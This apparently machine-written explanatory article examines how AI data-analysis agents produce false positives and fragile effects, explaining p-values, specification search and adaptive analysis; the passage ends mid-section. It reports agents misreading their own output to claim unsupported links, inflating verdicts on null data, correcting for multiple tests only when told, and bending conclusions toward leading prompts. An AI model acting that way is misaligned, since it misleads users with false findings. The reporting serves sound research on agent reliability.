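# How reliable are AI agents that analyse data? False positives, fragile effects and errors that users miss

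## What a data-analysis agent does and how it can report an effect that is not there

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs statistical code in a loop, reads the results and reports a conclusion. The user supplies a dataset and a question in plain English. The best-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both began as tools for programmers, but they can also analyse a survey, a clinical trial or a file of sales records. Sometimes an agent reports an effect that does not exist, an error statisticians call a *false positive*. The agent can present this false effect with a graph, a significance test and a plausible explanation.

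In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski described giving Claude Code a file on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. A few minutes later, the agent reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities each month. The correlation was -0.23, with a p-value of 0.019, which is statistically significant by the usual convention. The agent added that people with no formal education reported nearly two and a half times as many activities as people with undergraduate degrees. Activity rose slightly among postgraduates, and the agent suggested that flexible schedules might be the reason.

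Kucharski had invented the people in the file, and their five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures were random noise. (Data built so that the effect in question is absent are called *null data*.) The agent was able to correct for multiple comparisons, but did so only after Kucharski, who knew the data were random, pointed out that it had made many. It then counted about 25 tests and multiplied its p-value by 25, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. That gave 0.475, and the agent withdrew the finding.

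A fresh session on the same file produced different findings. The agent now said that women reported 12.4 leisure activities a month against 5.8 for men (p = 0.0001), and that the link between screen time and physical activity reversed with age. This is hard to reconcile with the first session, in which the agent had called its education result the strongest in a sweep of all pairwise correlations and group comparisons, yet had either skipped the gap between men and women or tested it differently. The correction would not have ruled out that gap either, since 25 times 0.0001 is only 0.0025. Kucharski does not name the model version, and two sessions are too few to estimate an error rate. Asking for "interesting patterns" also encourages the agent to search, which a precise question does not.

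Researchers are using agents for a growing share of this work. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reported that 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had tried AI chatbots in research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 6% among public health researchers. The sample was not representative, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to its own product. Anthropic's follow-up, *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), reported that the share of regular users had doubled to 40% by October. Anthropic had given 400 of the researchers free access to Claude Code in the meantime, which may account for part of the rise. Those 400 were more likely than a control group to use AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks (39%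 against 28%), which repeat an analysis with different choices and are meant to catch fragile results.

Other counts use looser categories. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) summarised a survey of 322 members of an American public policy association, in which 29% said they had used AI coding tools of some kind in the past year. Use is also growing well beyond universities. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside software development.

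### The statistics behind a finding

Kucharski's leisure result is useful for explaining two statistical terms because we know whether the effect is real. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the effect is zero, which here means that education and leisure are unrelated in the population the 100 people represent. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. Here it was 0.019, so if education and leisure were unrelated, about one sample in 53 would show a correlation at least this strong by chance. People often misread this as a 1.9% chance that the null hypothesis is true, but in Kucharski's file the null hypothesis was certainly true even though the p-value was 0.019.

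By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, the *5% significance level*. On null data, a valid test gives a significant result one time in twenty. This rate applies to a single test that the analyst chose before looking at the data, and each further test raises the chance of at least one significant result. With a strict threshold, however, a test can easily miss a real effect in a small sample. A procedure's *detection rate*, which statisticians call power, is how often it reports an effect that exists.

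A *confidence interval* gives a range instead of a yes or no. 95% intervals computed in the standard way contain the true value in 95% of samples. For a correlation of -0.23 among 100 people, the usual approximation gives an interval from roughly -0.4 to -0.03. Zero lies just outside it, consistent with a p-value a little under 0.05. The true correlation was zero, so this interval is one of the 5% that miss the true value. It is also wide enough that the finding, even taken at face value, was compatible with anything from a moderate relationship to a negligible one.

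All these quantities can be calculated only once the analyst has decided what to measure, and a question in plain English rarely specifies that. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, for example, one of the questions that Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked Codex was "Is a lower student-teacher ratio associated with higher academic performance?" This could refer to the overall difference in test scores between school districts with small and large classes, the same difference among districts with similar incomes, or the gain a district would see if it hired more teachers. These are different *estimands*, the exact quantities that an analysis sets out to estimate, and the answers can differ even in sign.

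Poor districts may have both larger classes and lower scores, and in a raw comparison the effects of poverty would then look like effects of class size. To avoid this, the analyst can add district income to the statistical model as a *control variable*, so that the estimate reflects differences in class size between districts of similar income. A full set of such choices (outcome, sample, controls, model and test) is a *specification*. Three ways to measure performance, two rules for excluding small districts, four sets of controls and two types of model give 48 specifications, and a competent analyst could defend many of them.

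### From the files to the verdict

A data-analysis agent inspects files, executes commands and acts on the results, whereas a chatbot can suggest a specification but leaves the user to carry it out. This works well for simple requests. Pepinsky (2026) reported in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that Claude Code could fit and plot a regression from a file of survey data without trouble. A *run* is one complete analysis by one agent, from reading the data to the final report.

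In the experiments of Rewolinski and colleagues, each run began with a folder containing the data, a description of the columns with the research question, a list of permitted software packages and a page of instructions. The researchers instructed the agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, to act as an expert data scientist, to finish with an explanation and a score from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes"), and to give a "No" to any relationship without consistent statistical significance. Other researchers restrict agents less. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5 could install Python and R packages and search the web without restriction while testing whether immigration reduces support for social policy.

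One GPT-5.2-Codex run shows where an agent makes choices. The agent was asked whether age, sex and help from another animal influence how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts. Rewolinski and colleagues had shuffled every column of the data separately, so any remaining relationship was due to chance. After reading the files, the agent chose to define "efficiency" as nuts opened per second. The question specified the explanatory variables, so the remaining choice was the statistical model. The agent first fitted a Poisson regression, a common choice for counts, but the output showed that the counts varied about 32 times more than that model allows. It therefore switched to a negative binomial regression, which can account for the extra variation.

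Most statisticians would have made the same repair, but it still meant that the agent changed its analysis in response to results. The new model happened to show a significant effect of sex, with males cracking nuts at half the rate of females (p = 0.012). Age and help were not significant. The agent also fitted an ordinary linear regression to the same rates, in which no variable was significant, including sex. The two models disagreed, and the agent had to give a single score. It gave 60 and called the answer a weak yes.

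This last step, from estimates to a verdict on the hypothesis, can go wrong even when the earlier steps are sound. On another shuffled dataset, the agent was asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs. It ran two sensible tests and got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are clearly not evidence of a link. It then wrote that the data supported a link and scored the answer 80. It had misread its own output, against explicit instructions.

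The conclusion also seems to be the least stable part of the process. Rewolinski and colleagues used a different agent system, which splits the work into separate steps, to produce 300 analyses of ten datasets with slightly different inputs. A language model then rated how similar the analyses were at each step. Explanatory variables varied least, because the question usually determines them. Control variables and models varied more, and conclusions varied most. The ratings measure disagreement between runs, not error, and they depend on the rating model's judgement of similarity. Still, the order is consistent with the chimpanzee run, in which the agent had little freedom at the start and a good deal at the end.

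Nothing in the agent's loop reliably stops a bad choice. When an agent writes ordinary software, a mistake often produces a crash or a failed test, which the agent can use to correct itself. An article in Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, pointed out that statistical mistakes give no such signal. Code that filters the wrong group of respondents, or treats a missing-value code as a real answer, still runs and returns a number. The choices are also hard to find afterwards. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, looked through several archives of political science code and estimated that a typical project takes 500 to 2,500 lines, any of which may contain a decision that the final report leaves out.

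### Three routes to a false affirmative answer

Apart from simple misreading and the one-in-twenty chance of a false positive in a single honest test, an agent can reach a false "Yes" in three ways.

*Specification search* means trying several specifications on the same data and using their results to choose which one to report. On shuffled data about 629 children at eight sites, GPT-5.2-Codex found no effect of age but scored the answer 70, largely because of differences between sites, where the smallest p-value was 0.006. A search that ends in a significant result is *p-hacking* if the report does not disclose the search, even if nobody intended it. The chimpanzee run was not p-hacking by that definition, because the agent's explanation mentioned the linear regression that found nothing, but the agent still based its verdict on the favourable model.

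A *fragile effect* is an estimate that vanishes or changes sign under a small, reasonable change to the data or the analysis. Suppose an agent runs a single sensible regression and reports that smaller classes raise test scores, but the estimate falls to zero when someone leaves out four unusual districts. The agent did not try several regressions and pick one, it hid nothing, and rerunning its code gives the same answer. Fragility means that the reported p-value overstates how strongly the data support the effect. The effect may still be real, since a real effect can appear only after the analyst adds the right control variable.

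The remaining cause is *incidental inputs*, features of the prompt or the file that should not change the conclusion. An agent might find that class size matters when the user says they strongly believe it does, and find no effect in the same file when the user says they strongly believe it does not. Rewolinski and colleagues tested such leading statements. They also added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1", and swapped the names among the columns without changing the written descriptions. Whether column names are incidental is debatable, because an analyst needs to know what a variable means to choose controls. A name is incidental only if the description supplies the same information. The researchers acknowledge that leading statements can also sway human analysts.

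In practice, these routes overlap. A user's stated belief can set off a search, and a search tends to end at a fragile effect, because a result that appears in only one of many specifications disappears under the others. Detecting each route still takes different evidence. A log of every analysis the agent ran will show a search, but it won't show that an effect is fragile if the agent found it on the first attempt. Column names or a leading statement may influence the agent without leaving a trace in any single run, and this influence becomes visible only when someone changes the input and runs the agent again.

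## Why searching through analyses produces false positives

On null data, a valid test at the 5% level avoids a false positive 95% of the time. If an agent runs k independent tests, the chance that it avoids a false positive in all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

1 - (1 - 0.05)^k

If each independent test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. Kucharski's agent counted about 25 tests on its file of random numbers, for which the same calculation gives 72%.

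The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is rarely true of specifications run on the same data. Suppose an agent regresses test scores on class size, then repeats the regression with district income as a control. Both regressions use the same districts, so if a few high-scoring districts happen to have small classes, both estimates shift in the same direction. The second regression therefore adds less to the chance of a false positive than an independent test would. If two specifications always gave the same answer, trying both would leave the false positive rate at 5%.

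*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured the difference by simulating 15,000 null datasets, each with two outcomes correlated at 0.5, and testing each outcome and the average of the two. At least one of the three tests was significant in 9.5% of the datasets, compared with the 14.3% that the formula gives for three independent tests. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) found a false-positive rate of roughly 40% with ten uncorrelated outcomes, as the formula predicts, and lower rates when the outcomes were correlated. Larger samples did not reduce the false-positive rate, since a valid test has a 5% rate at any sample size.

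Correlation reduces the effect of one kind of choice, but choices of different kinds add up. Simmons and colleagues also simulated a researcher who could choose between two outcomes, add ten participants per group if the first test was not significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%, and a reader who saw only the significant analysis could not tell that others had been tried. The researchers then made such choices in a real experiment with 20 students. They found that students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040).

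The 60.7% figure does not apply directly to an agent with a fixed file, because the agent cannot recruit more participants. But the simulations may also include less searching than an agent could do. Stefan and Schönbrodt limited their searches to what seemed plausible for researchers who do not automate the process. An agent can write a script in seconds that loops through control variables, though only experiments on null data can show how often agents actually search this way.

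### When a single test is enough

An agent can run one test, report it honestly and still have an inflated false-positive rate. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguished a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best from one who runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. They thought the second was far more common. Researchers accused of fishing for results tend to reply, truthfully, that they did only one analysis, but Gelman and Loken argued that this does not solve the problem.

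Their example is a theory that Democrats do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care, and Republicans when the questions concern the military. A researcher who found this pattern only among men could say that men are more ideological, and one who found it only among women could say that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to support the theory.

Suppose the researcher looks at the averages, sees that the pattern is stronger relative to the noise among men than among women, and tests only the men. The researcher would have tested only the women if the pattern had been stronger among them. If there is no true effect in either group, this single test is significant whenever either of the two possible tests would have been. Its false-positive rate is therefore 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had run both tests and reported the better one.

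Gelman and Loken argued that a p-value is a claim about other samples, so it depends on how the analyst would have analysed them. They conceded that it can therefore seem unfair to criticise a paper for analyses that nobody ran. Nobody can observe what a human researcher would have done with other samples. An agent is easier to study, because anyone can give it a shuffled copy of the data and see which analysis it picks.

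Some choices guided by the data do little to raise the risk of a false positive. In the chimpanzee run, GPT-5.2-Codex first changed models because of the spread of the counts. That spread carries little information about whether males or females crack nuts faster, so the change by itself should not have favoured a false positive. The agent then based its verdict on the model with a significant sex effect. That choice could favour a false positive because it depended on the effect being tested.

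### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Agents make many such choices in sequence, and each result can shape the next step. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) developed a mathematical theory of this process in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Any number computed from a sample reflects both the population and chance patterns in that sample. When an analyst uses that number to choose the next question, the chance patterns affect that choice too. The same data then seem to confirm the new hypothesis, because they still contain the patterns that suggested it. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) noted in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that agents work in a loop that fits this description, and that the problem can arise even when no single step looks unsound.

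An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how fast the error can grow. In a concrete version, 100 people take a training course that has no effect, and an agent has 25 independent measures of how each person changed. The agent calculates the average change in each measure and combines all 25 into one index, reversing the sign of any measure whose average fell. The chance change in every measure then raises the index. If each measure has a standard deviation of 1 and the index is scaled to have the same standard deviation, the expected average of the index is the square root of 2d/(πn), where d is the number of measures and n the number of people. Here that is 0.4, although the true value is zero.

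An index fixed in advance would have a standard error of 0.1. By that measure, the agent's index is about four standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 0.0001, and the same method would give a significant result on nearly every random dataset. The Bonferroni correction does not help if it counts only the 26 calculations the agent made, because multiplying the p-value by 26 still leaves it below 0.002. The correction would have to count every index the agent might have built had the data been different, and there are more than 33 million ways to assign 25 signs.

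Analysts often guard against this by setting aside part of the data, called a *holdout*, and checking their conclusion on it at the end, but this check is valid only once. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who used the holdout more than once. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst picked the variables most correlated with the labels in one half of the data, kept those with similar correlations in the holdout, built a classifier from them, and measured its accuracy on the same holdout. With 500 variables, the measured accuracy was over 63%.

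The theory also shows how much more data an analyst may need when questions depend on earlier answers. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the sample needed to answer them to a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 questions to 1,000 roughly triples it. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the analyst uses ordinary sample averages, the required sample can grow in proportion to the number of questions, so the same change can require a hundred times as much data. This is the worst case, in which the questions exploit chance patterns in the sample about as strongly as possible. An agent that asks mostly routine questions would need far less data, but the theory does not provide a way to estimate how much less.

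### Why selected effects are too large

Selecting significant results also distorts real effects. Suppose a course raises exam scores by 2 points, and the estimate has a standard error of 2 points. An estimate is significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so any study that finds a significant benefit will report a gain of at least 3.9 points, nearly double the true effect.

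van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, set out the general case. Let s be the true effect divided by its standard error, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The detection rate is:

Φ(s - 1.96) + 1 - Φ(s + 1.96)

For the exam course, s is 1 and the formula gives 17%. Among studies that reach significance in the right direction, the average estimate is about 5 points, or 2.5 times the true effect. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor the *exaggeration ratio*. It recommends that researchers calculate the ratio for their own designs, along with the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. That chance is a little under 1% here.

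van Zwet and Cator proved that the exaggeration grows as the detection rate falls. They also proved that confidence intervals become unreliable after selection when the detection rate is 50% or less. In the exam example, the 95% intervals of the significant studies contain the true effect only about 84% of the time. Detection rates this low are common even in careful research. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) put the median for randomised trials at 13%, at which a significant result overstates the effect about 2.9 times.

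A stricter threshold makes this bias worse. With a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests, the exam course would need a p-value below 0.002, which requires an estimate of about 6.2 points. Fewer than 2% of studies would meet that threshold, and their estimates would average nearly 7 points. The correction protects against false positives, but an agent that applies it and then reports the surviving estimate without adjustment greatly overstates the effect. Choosing the largest of several estimates causes a similar bias, even without a significance threshold.

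### How many positive reports are true

A 5% false-positive rate does not mean that 95% of positive reports are true. That share also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with, as Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, emphasised. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, D the detection rate and α the false-positive rate, then:

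share of positive reports that are true = πD / (πD + (1 - π)α)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and the tests have a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The tests would detect 50 of the 100 real effects and give false positives for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. Only 50 of the 95 positive results, or 53%, would be true, even though every test worked correctly. If half the hypotheses were true, the share would be 91%.

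Searching through analyses raises α, the false positive rate. If it rose to the 60.7% that Simmons and colleagues found for four flexible research choices combined, the 900 false hypotheses would produce 546 positive reports. Only about 15% of the agent's positive reports would then be correct, even if it detected every real effect.

Milder searching reduces the share of reported effects that are real by much less, because it also gives the agent more chances to detect real effects. Suppose an agent tests two correlated outcomes and their average, as in the simulation with the 9.5% false-positive rate. If a real effect shifts both outcomes equally, and a test of either one detects it half the time, the three tests together detect it about 69% of the time. The share of reported effects that are real then falls from 53% to about 45%. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on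 replicability* (2020) modelled this trade-off for researchers who report only the outcomes that reach significance. In such models, the share of hypotheses that are true can affect replicability more than a modest amount of selective reporting does.

The formula is simple arithmetic, but researchers dispute how to apply it. Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to Ioannidis, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. They objected that his proof was partly circular, because his model allowed even strong studies to supply only modest evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) recounts that critics have also called the assumed share of true hypotheses too low. Nobody knows this share for the hypotheses that data-analysis agents test. It is probably low when a user asks an agent to find anything interesting in a large file,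 and higher when the user brings a hypothesis that earlier work supports well.

### Iteration in software and in data analysis

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that repeated attempts move an agent towards a working program when it writes software, but not towards a true conclusion when it analyses data. In software, each failed test rules out some wrong programs. In data analysis, the agent changes the code and the analytic choices but tests every attempt on the same dataset. A significant result may look like a passed test, but it rules out very little if the agent adjusted the analysis until the result appeared. On this view, further analysis mostly adds plausible explanations, and only new experiments can rule them out.

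Fa and Culjak illustrated the argument by having two GPT-5.2-Codex agents analyse data from a large American health survey. They told one agent to produce an analysis consistent with the hypothesis that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to produce one consistent with no association. The first agent reported that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

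This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompts prescribed different specifications from the start. The first agent had to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for a long list of background variables, while the second had to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. Each could try only one more specification if the first result was in the wrong direction. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can determine a result, but it barely tests the effect of iteration. The two results are also compatible, since the second agent's confidence interval, in the same units, ran from -0.050 to +0.060 and included the first agent's estimate.

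The general argument holds even though the demonstration is weak, but software and statistics differ less sharply than it implies. An automatic check does not guarantee convergence if an agent can tune its work to the check. On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a fixed test set. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that final scores on unused data frequently show that entrants have overfitted to that test set. A coding agent that keeps adjusting a program until it passes an incomplete set of tests can fail in the same way.

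Iteration does improve some parts of a data analysis. An agent can find a mistake in its code by running it on simulated data with a known answer, or replace a model that clearly does not fit. Trying many specifications is also harmless if the agent reports all of them, and it is often useful because disagreement among them exposes a fragile effect. Gelman and Loken noted that the problem of multiple possible analyses shrinks when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Most reasonable specifications will then agree.

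POPPER, a system that Fa and Culjak described, complicates their own claim. Published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, it uses only existing databases. Its agents design a sequence of tests that could refute a hypothesis, and it combines the results to control the overall false-positive rate. This kind of control, like locking an analysis before anyone sees the outcomes, reduces the false positives that come from repeated testing without requiring a new experiment. Neither method can correct a database that measures the wrong thing. Fa and Culjak pointed to a case in which POPPER's developers traced a false positive to a real statistical association that did not support the biological conclusion.

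Findings from a search should be tested on new data, because a chance pattern in the first sample is unlikely to recur. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, showed that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, suppose a finding counts only if the same test, unchanged, is significant again in a second independent sample. About 25 real effects and 2 false ones would pass, so the share of true reports would rise from 53% to 92%, but half of the real effects found the first time would be lost. The second sample does not have to come from an experiment to guard against chance findings, but without one it cannot establish what causes an association. If depression keeps people indoors and so lowers their vitamin D, the same correlation will keep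 appearing in new surveys, and only a trial that assigns vitamin D at random can show whether taking it relieves depression.

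## Experiments on data with no effect in them

When a dataset contains no effect, any effect that an agent reports is a false positive, so researchers can measure the agent's false positive rate by counting these reports. An agent that always answered "No" would have no false positives but would miss every real effect, so a useful experiment also includes datasets with a known effect, to measure how often the agent detects it.

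Liu (2026), in *Are LLM Research Agents Reliable Judges of Predictability?*, ran such an experiment on four models, asking whether an asset's monthly returns can be forecast better than by using their historical average. Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight candidate predictors. One of the eight carried information about the next month's return in some datasets, but none did in the null datasets.

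The agent wrote Python code in a closed environment and had up to 40 steps for running code or testing specifications. It then submitted a forecasting model, a verdict on whether that model would beat the average, and the probability that it would. Liu rescaled the data and removed all names, so the agent had only the numbers to work with. The instructions did not mention a significance level, so each agent had to decide how much evidence was enough.

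### False positives in 110 null datasets

All four agents reported a signal in far more than 5% of the null datasets. Opus 5.5 is from Anthropic, the two GPT-6.1 models are from OpenAI, and Qwen3-32B is from Alibaba. Qwen3-32B is much smaller than the others, and anyone can download it and run it on a single workstation.

| Analyst | Null datasets with a reported signal | 95% interval | Datasets where only the agent, or only the test, reported one |
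|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 11–24% | 10 and 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 25–43% | 28 and 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 27–45% | 38 and 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 35–53% | 40 and 1 |
| Holm-adjusted regression test | 8% | | |

The last row shows a conventional test that Liu ran on the same 110 datasets. It regresses returns on each of nine candidates: the eight predictors and the asset's own average return over the past year. It then applies the Holm adjustment, which sorts the nine p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. Only the candidates before the first p-value that misses its threshold count as significant.

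Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated, provided that each p-value is valid. It can find more effects than the Bonferroni correction, which would apply a p-value threshold of 0.0056 to all nine candidates. The two methods always give the same answer to Liu's question, because the answer is "Yes" if any candidate passes. That depends only on the smallest p-value, and its threshold is the same under both methods. The test's 8% is a little above the 5% target, partly because its p-values are slightly too small. In a larger simulation of 4,000 null datasets, it reported a signal in 6.6%.

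An analyst who tested eight independent predictors at the 5% level and accepted any that passed would report a false positive in 34% of null datasets. Opus 5.5 and Qwen3-32B had almost exactly the same rate, but this does not show that they used this method. In an earlier set of 70 null datasets, Opus 5.5 had reported a signal in only 21%. Liu's exploratory check suggested that the later datasets happened to contain more predictors that were significant by chance.

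The agents' stated probabilities show more clearly what rule they followed. In all 3,990 of their runs, the three commercial models gave a positive verdict exactly when they put the probability of beating the average at one half or more. This could be a sensible rule for someone who must choose between two forecasts, but it requires accurate probabilities, and theirs were poor. Liu compared changes in an agent's stated odds with changes in the observed odds of success, both on a logarithmic scale. If the probabilities were accurate, the two would change by the same amount. The observed odds changed about a third as much as the stated odds for Opus 5.5, and about a tenth as much for the GPT models.

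In 14 of its 15 false positives in the earlier datasets, Opus 5.5 mentioned multiple testing or data snooping without being prompted, but still kept its conclusion. Ignorance of the statistical problem therefore does not explain its false positives. Kucharski's agent also knew how to correct for multiple tests, but did so only when asked. Opus 5.5's false positives mattered in practice, because most of the accepted models came from noise. In the simpler null datasets, these models' forecasts for 360 later months, which Liu had kept hidden, were on average less accurate than the historical average.

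### An accidental signal in the null data

Liu's earlier null datasets accidentally contained a predictable pattern, which shows how hard it is to build data with no effect in them. To make the returns realistic, Liu had resampled the random shocks from the history of a real investment strategy. The pool contained only 758 values, so in the median dataset, 46% of the returns exactly repeated an earlier value. The shock that followed a repeated value was often the same as before, so an agent could forecast next month's return by looking up what followed the last time this month's return appeared.

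GPT-6.1 Terra reported a signal in 63% of the earlier null datasets, and half of those 44 reports came from models that used the repeats. These models did beat the average, so Terra was right about the data it had, although none of the eight predictors had any effect. Opus 5.5 never used the repeats, and Sol used them once in its 900 runs. The flaw emerged during an outside review after the results were known. Neither Liu's conventional tests nor the original design had exposed it. Liu then built the 110 datasets in the table with normally distributed shocks, which do not repeat. Terra's rate fell to 44%, still the highest of the four.

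### Detection at the same false-positive rate

Liu also planted weak signals in datasets, including some in which one predictor explained 1% of the variation in monthly returns. Opus 5.5 reported a signal in 74% of these datasets, compared with 56% for the Holm-adjusted test. The agent may have been better at finding real signals, or it may only have accepted weaker evidence. Any test will detect more real effects with a looser threshold, but it will also produce more false positives.

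To separate the two explanations, Liu loosened the threshold of the Holm-adjusted test until it produced false positives as often as each agent did. At the setting matched to Opus 5.5, the test detected 83% of the signals and the agent detected 74%. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 21 points in the test's favour to 2 points in the agent's. The test also detected more signals than Sol and Terra, by 10 and 3 points, but these gaps too were compatible with no difference. None of the three commercial agents showed an advantage over nine simple regressions, so their higher detection rates came from accepting weaker evidence.

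The comparison somewhat favoured the test, because Liu had generated the signals from the kind of linear relationship that a regression is designed to detect. An agent might do better where a signal takes a form that nobody thought to test for. But the result rules out the most charitable explanation for the false positives, that they are a side effect of a more sensitive analysis.

Qwen3-32B gave a positive verdict in 44% of datasets with the 1% signal and in 40% of comparable datasets with none, so its positive verdicts carried almost no information about whether a signal was present. Opus 5.5 had a similar false-positive rate, but its positive verdicts were somewhat informative, a difference that null data alone would not have revealed. Qwen3-32B also struggled with the task, and 86% of its runs needed at least one resubmission of the final model.

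### A stricter standard of evidence

If the agents accept too much because nobody has told them how much evidence to require, stating a threshold might help. Liu acknowledged that naming a significance level in the instructions could change the results, but did not test this. Liu did recalculate Opus 5.5's results, counting a verdict as positive only if the agent's stated probability of success reached 0.6 instead of 0.5. The false-positive rate fell from 34% to 5%, but detection of the 1% signals also fell, from 74% to 50%.

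With the 0.6 threshold, Opus 5.5 misses more real signals, but a larger share of its positive reports are true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. By its own standard, Opus 5.5 would report 74 of the 100 real signals and 306 (34%) of the 900 false ones, so only about 19% of its positive reports would be true. With the 0.6 threshold, it would report 50 real signals and 45 false ones, so about 53% would be true.

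The 53% is uncertain because it relies on a false positive rate of 5%, which is only five or six of the 110 null datasets. Liu also chose the 0.6 threshold after seeing the results, which tends to make it look better than it is. The Holm-adjusted test, with 8% false positives and 56% detection, would give 44%, but there are too few data to show which method is better.

The suitable threshold also differs between models, so 0.6 is not a general rule. Whether to apply a stricter standard depends on which is worse for the user, a missed effect or a false one.

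In another calculation, Liu replaced the agent's verdict with a fixed test at the 5% level. The agent still built the forecasting model, which the test then evaluated on the 360 hidden months. For the three commercial models, this kept false positives at or below 5% and detected 25% to 28% of the 1% signals. Detection was low because 360 months are too few to confirm such a weak signal reliably.

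Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, found more direct evidence that the rule for accepting a result matters more than who proposes it. They studied investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks by expected returns. A fixed script, a simple learning algorithm and a language model each proposed factors in a simulated market where the researchers knew which ones worked. Three lenient acceptance rules, each modelled on a common practice, accepted 0.26 to 0.85 false factors per proposal, and the figures were the same for all three proposers. A strict rule, which scored each factor only on returns that arrived after the proposal, accepted no false factors. On real Chinese stock data, the strict rule took about 500 trading days to accept a true factor.

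### A sentence about earlier research

A statement about previous findings shifted the agents' verdicts. Liu ran 160 of the earlier datasets three times with each commercial model, changing only the instructions. One version was neutral, one added that "prior research indicates a genuine timing signal exists in this data", and one added that forecasting this asset was very unlikely to work.

With the optimistic sentence, Opus 5.5's false-positive rate rose from 15% to 32%, and Sol's from 15% to 57%. With the sceptical sentence, Opus 5.5's rate fell to 10%, but its detection of real signals also fell, from 56% to 40%. Opus 5.5's verdict differed between versions in 50 of the 160 datasets, and Terra's in 100. When a verdict changed, it nearly always moved in the direction the sentence suggested. Each false-positive rate comes from only 40 null datasets, so the percentages are rough, but the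 pattern held in all three models.

An agent may be right to give such a sentence some weight. Earlier studies that found a signal are a reason to expect one, and they could reasonably tip a borderline case from "No" to "Yes". But a user who already believes in the signal because of earlier research, mentions this to the agent and gets a "Yes" may count the same research twice by treating the verdict as new evidence. In Liu's null datasets the sentence was also false, and the agents had 700 months of data they could use to check it.

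### Searching within a randomised experiment

Agents produced far fewer false positives in a setting that left them less to decide. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built null experiments from real databases of Formula 1 results, classified advertisements, Amazon products and beer reviews. They randomly assigned each driver, advertisement, product or user to a treatment or control group and then did nothing to either group, so the outcomes were real but the treatment effect was zero.

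The language model's only task was to choose adjustment variables. It specified them in a restricted format, and a fixed program calculated the estimate, the 95% interval and the p-value. Suppose the outcome is the number of beer ratings a user posts in the next 90 days. Some users post far more than others, which makes the comparison between the groups noisy. Adjusting for each user's past ratings removes some of the noise and narrows the confidence interval. Because a coin flip decided who was treated, adjustment variables fixed in advance do not favour either group.

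Each model had ten rounds in which to revise its choice. After each round it saw the results of every analysis it had tried, all calculated on the complete data. In the last round it submitted the analysis to report, which could be one it had tried earlier. The instructions also mentioned that the product team believed the treatment worked. He and colleagues ran 240 such experiments with each of eleven models, most of them open-weight, including several sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

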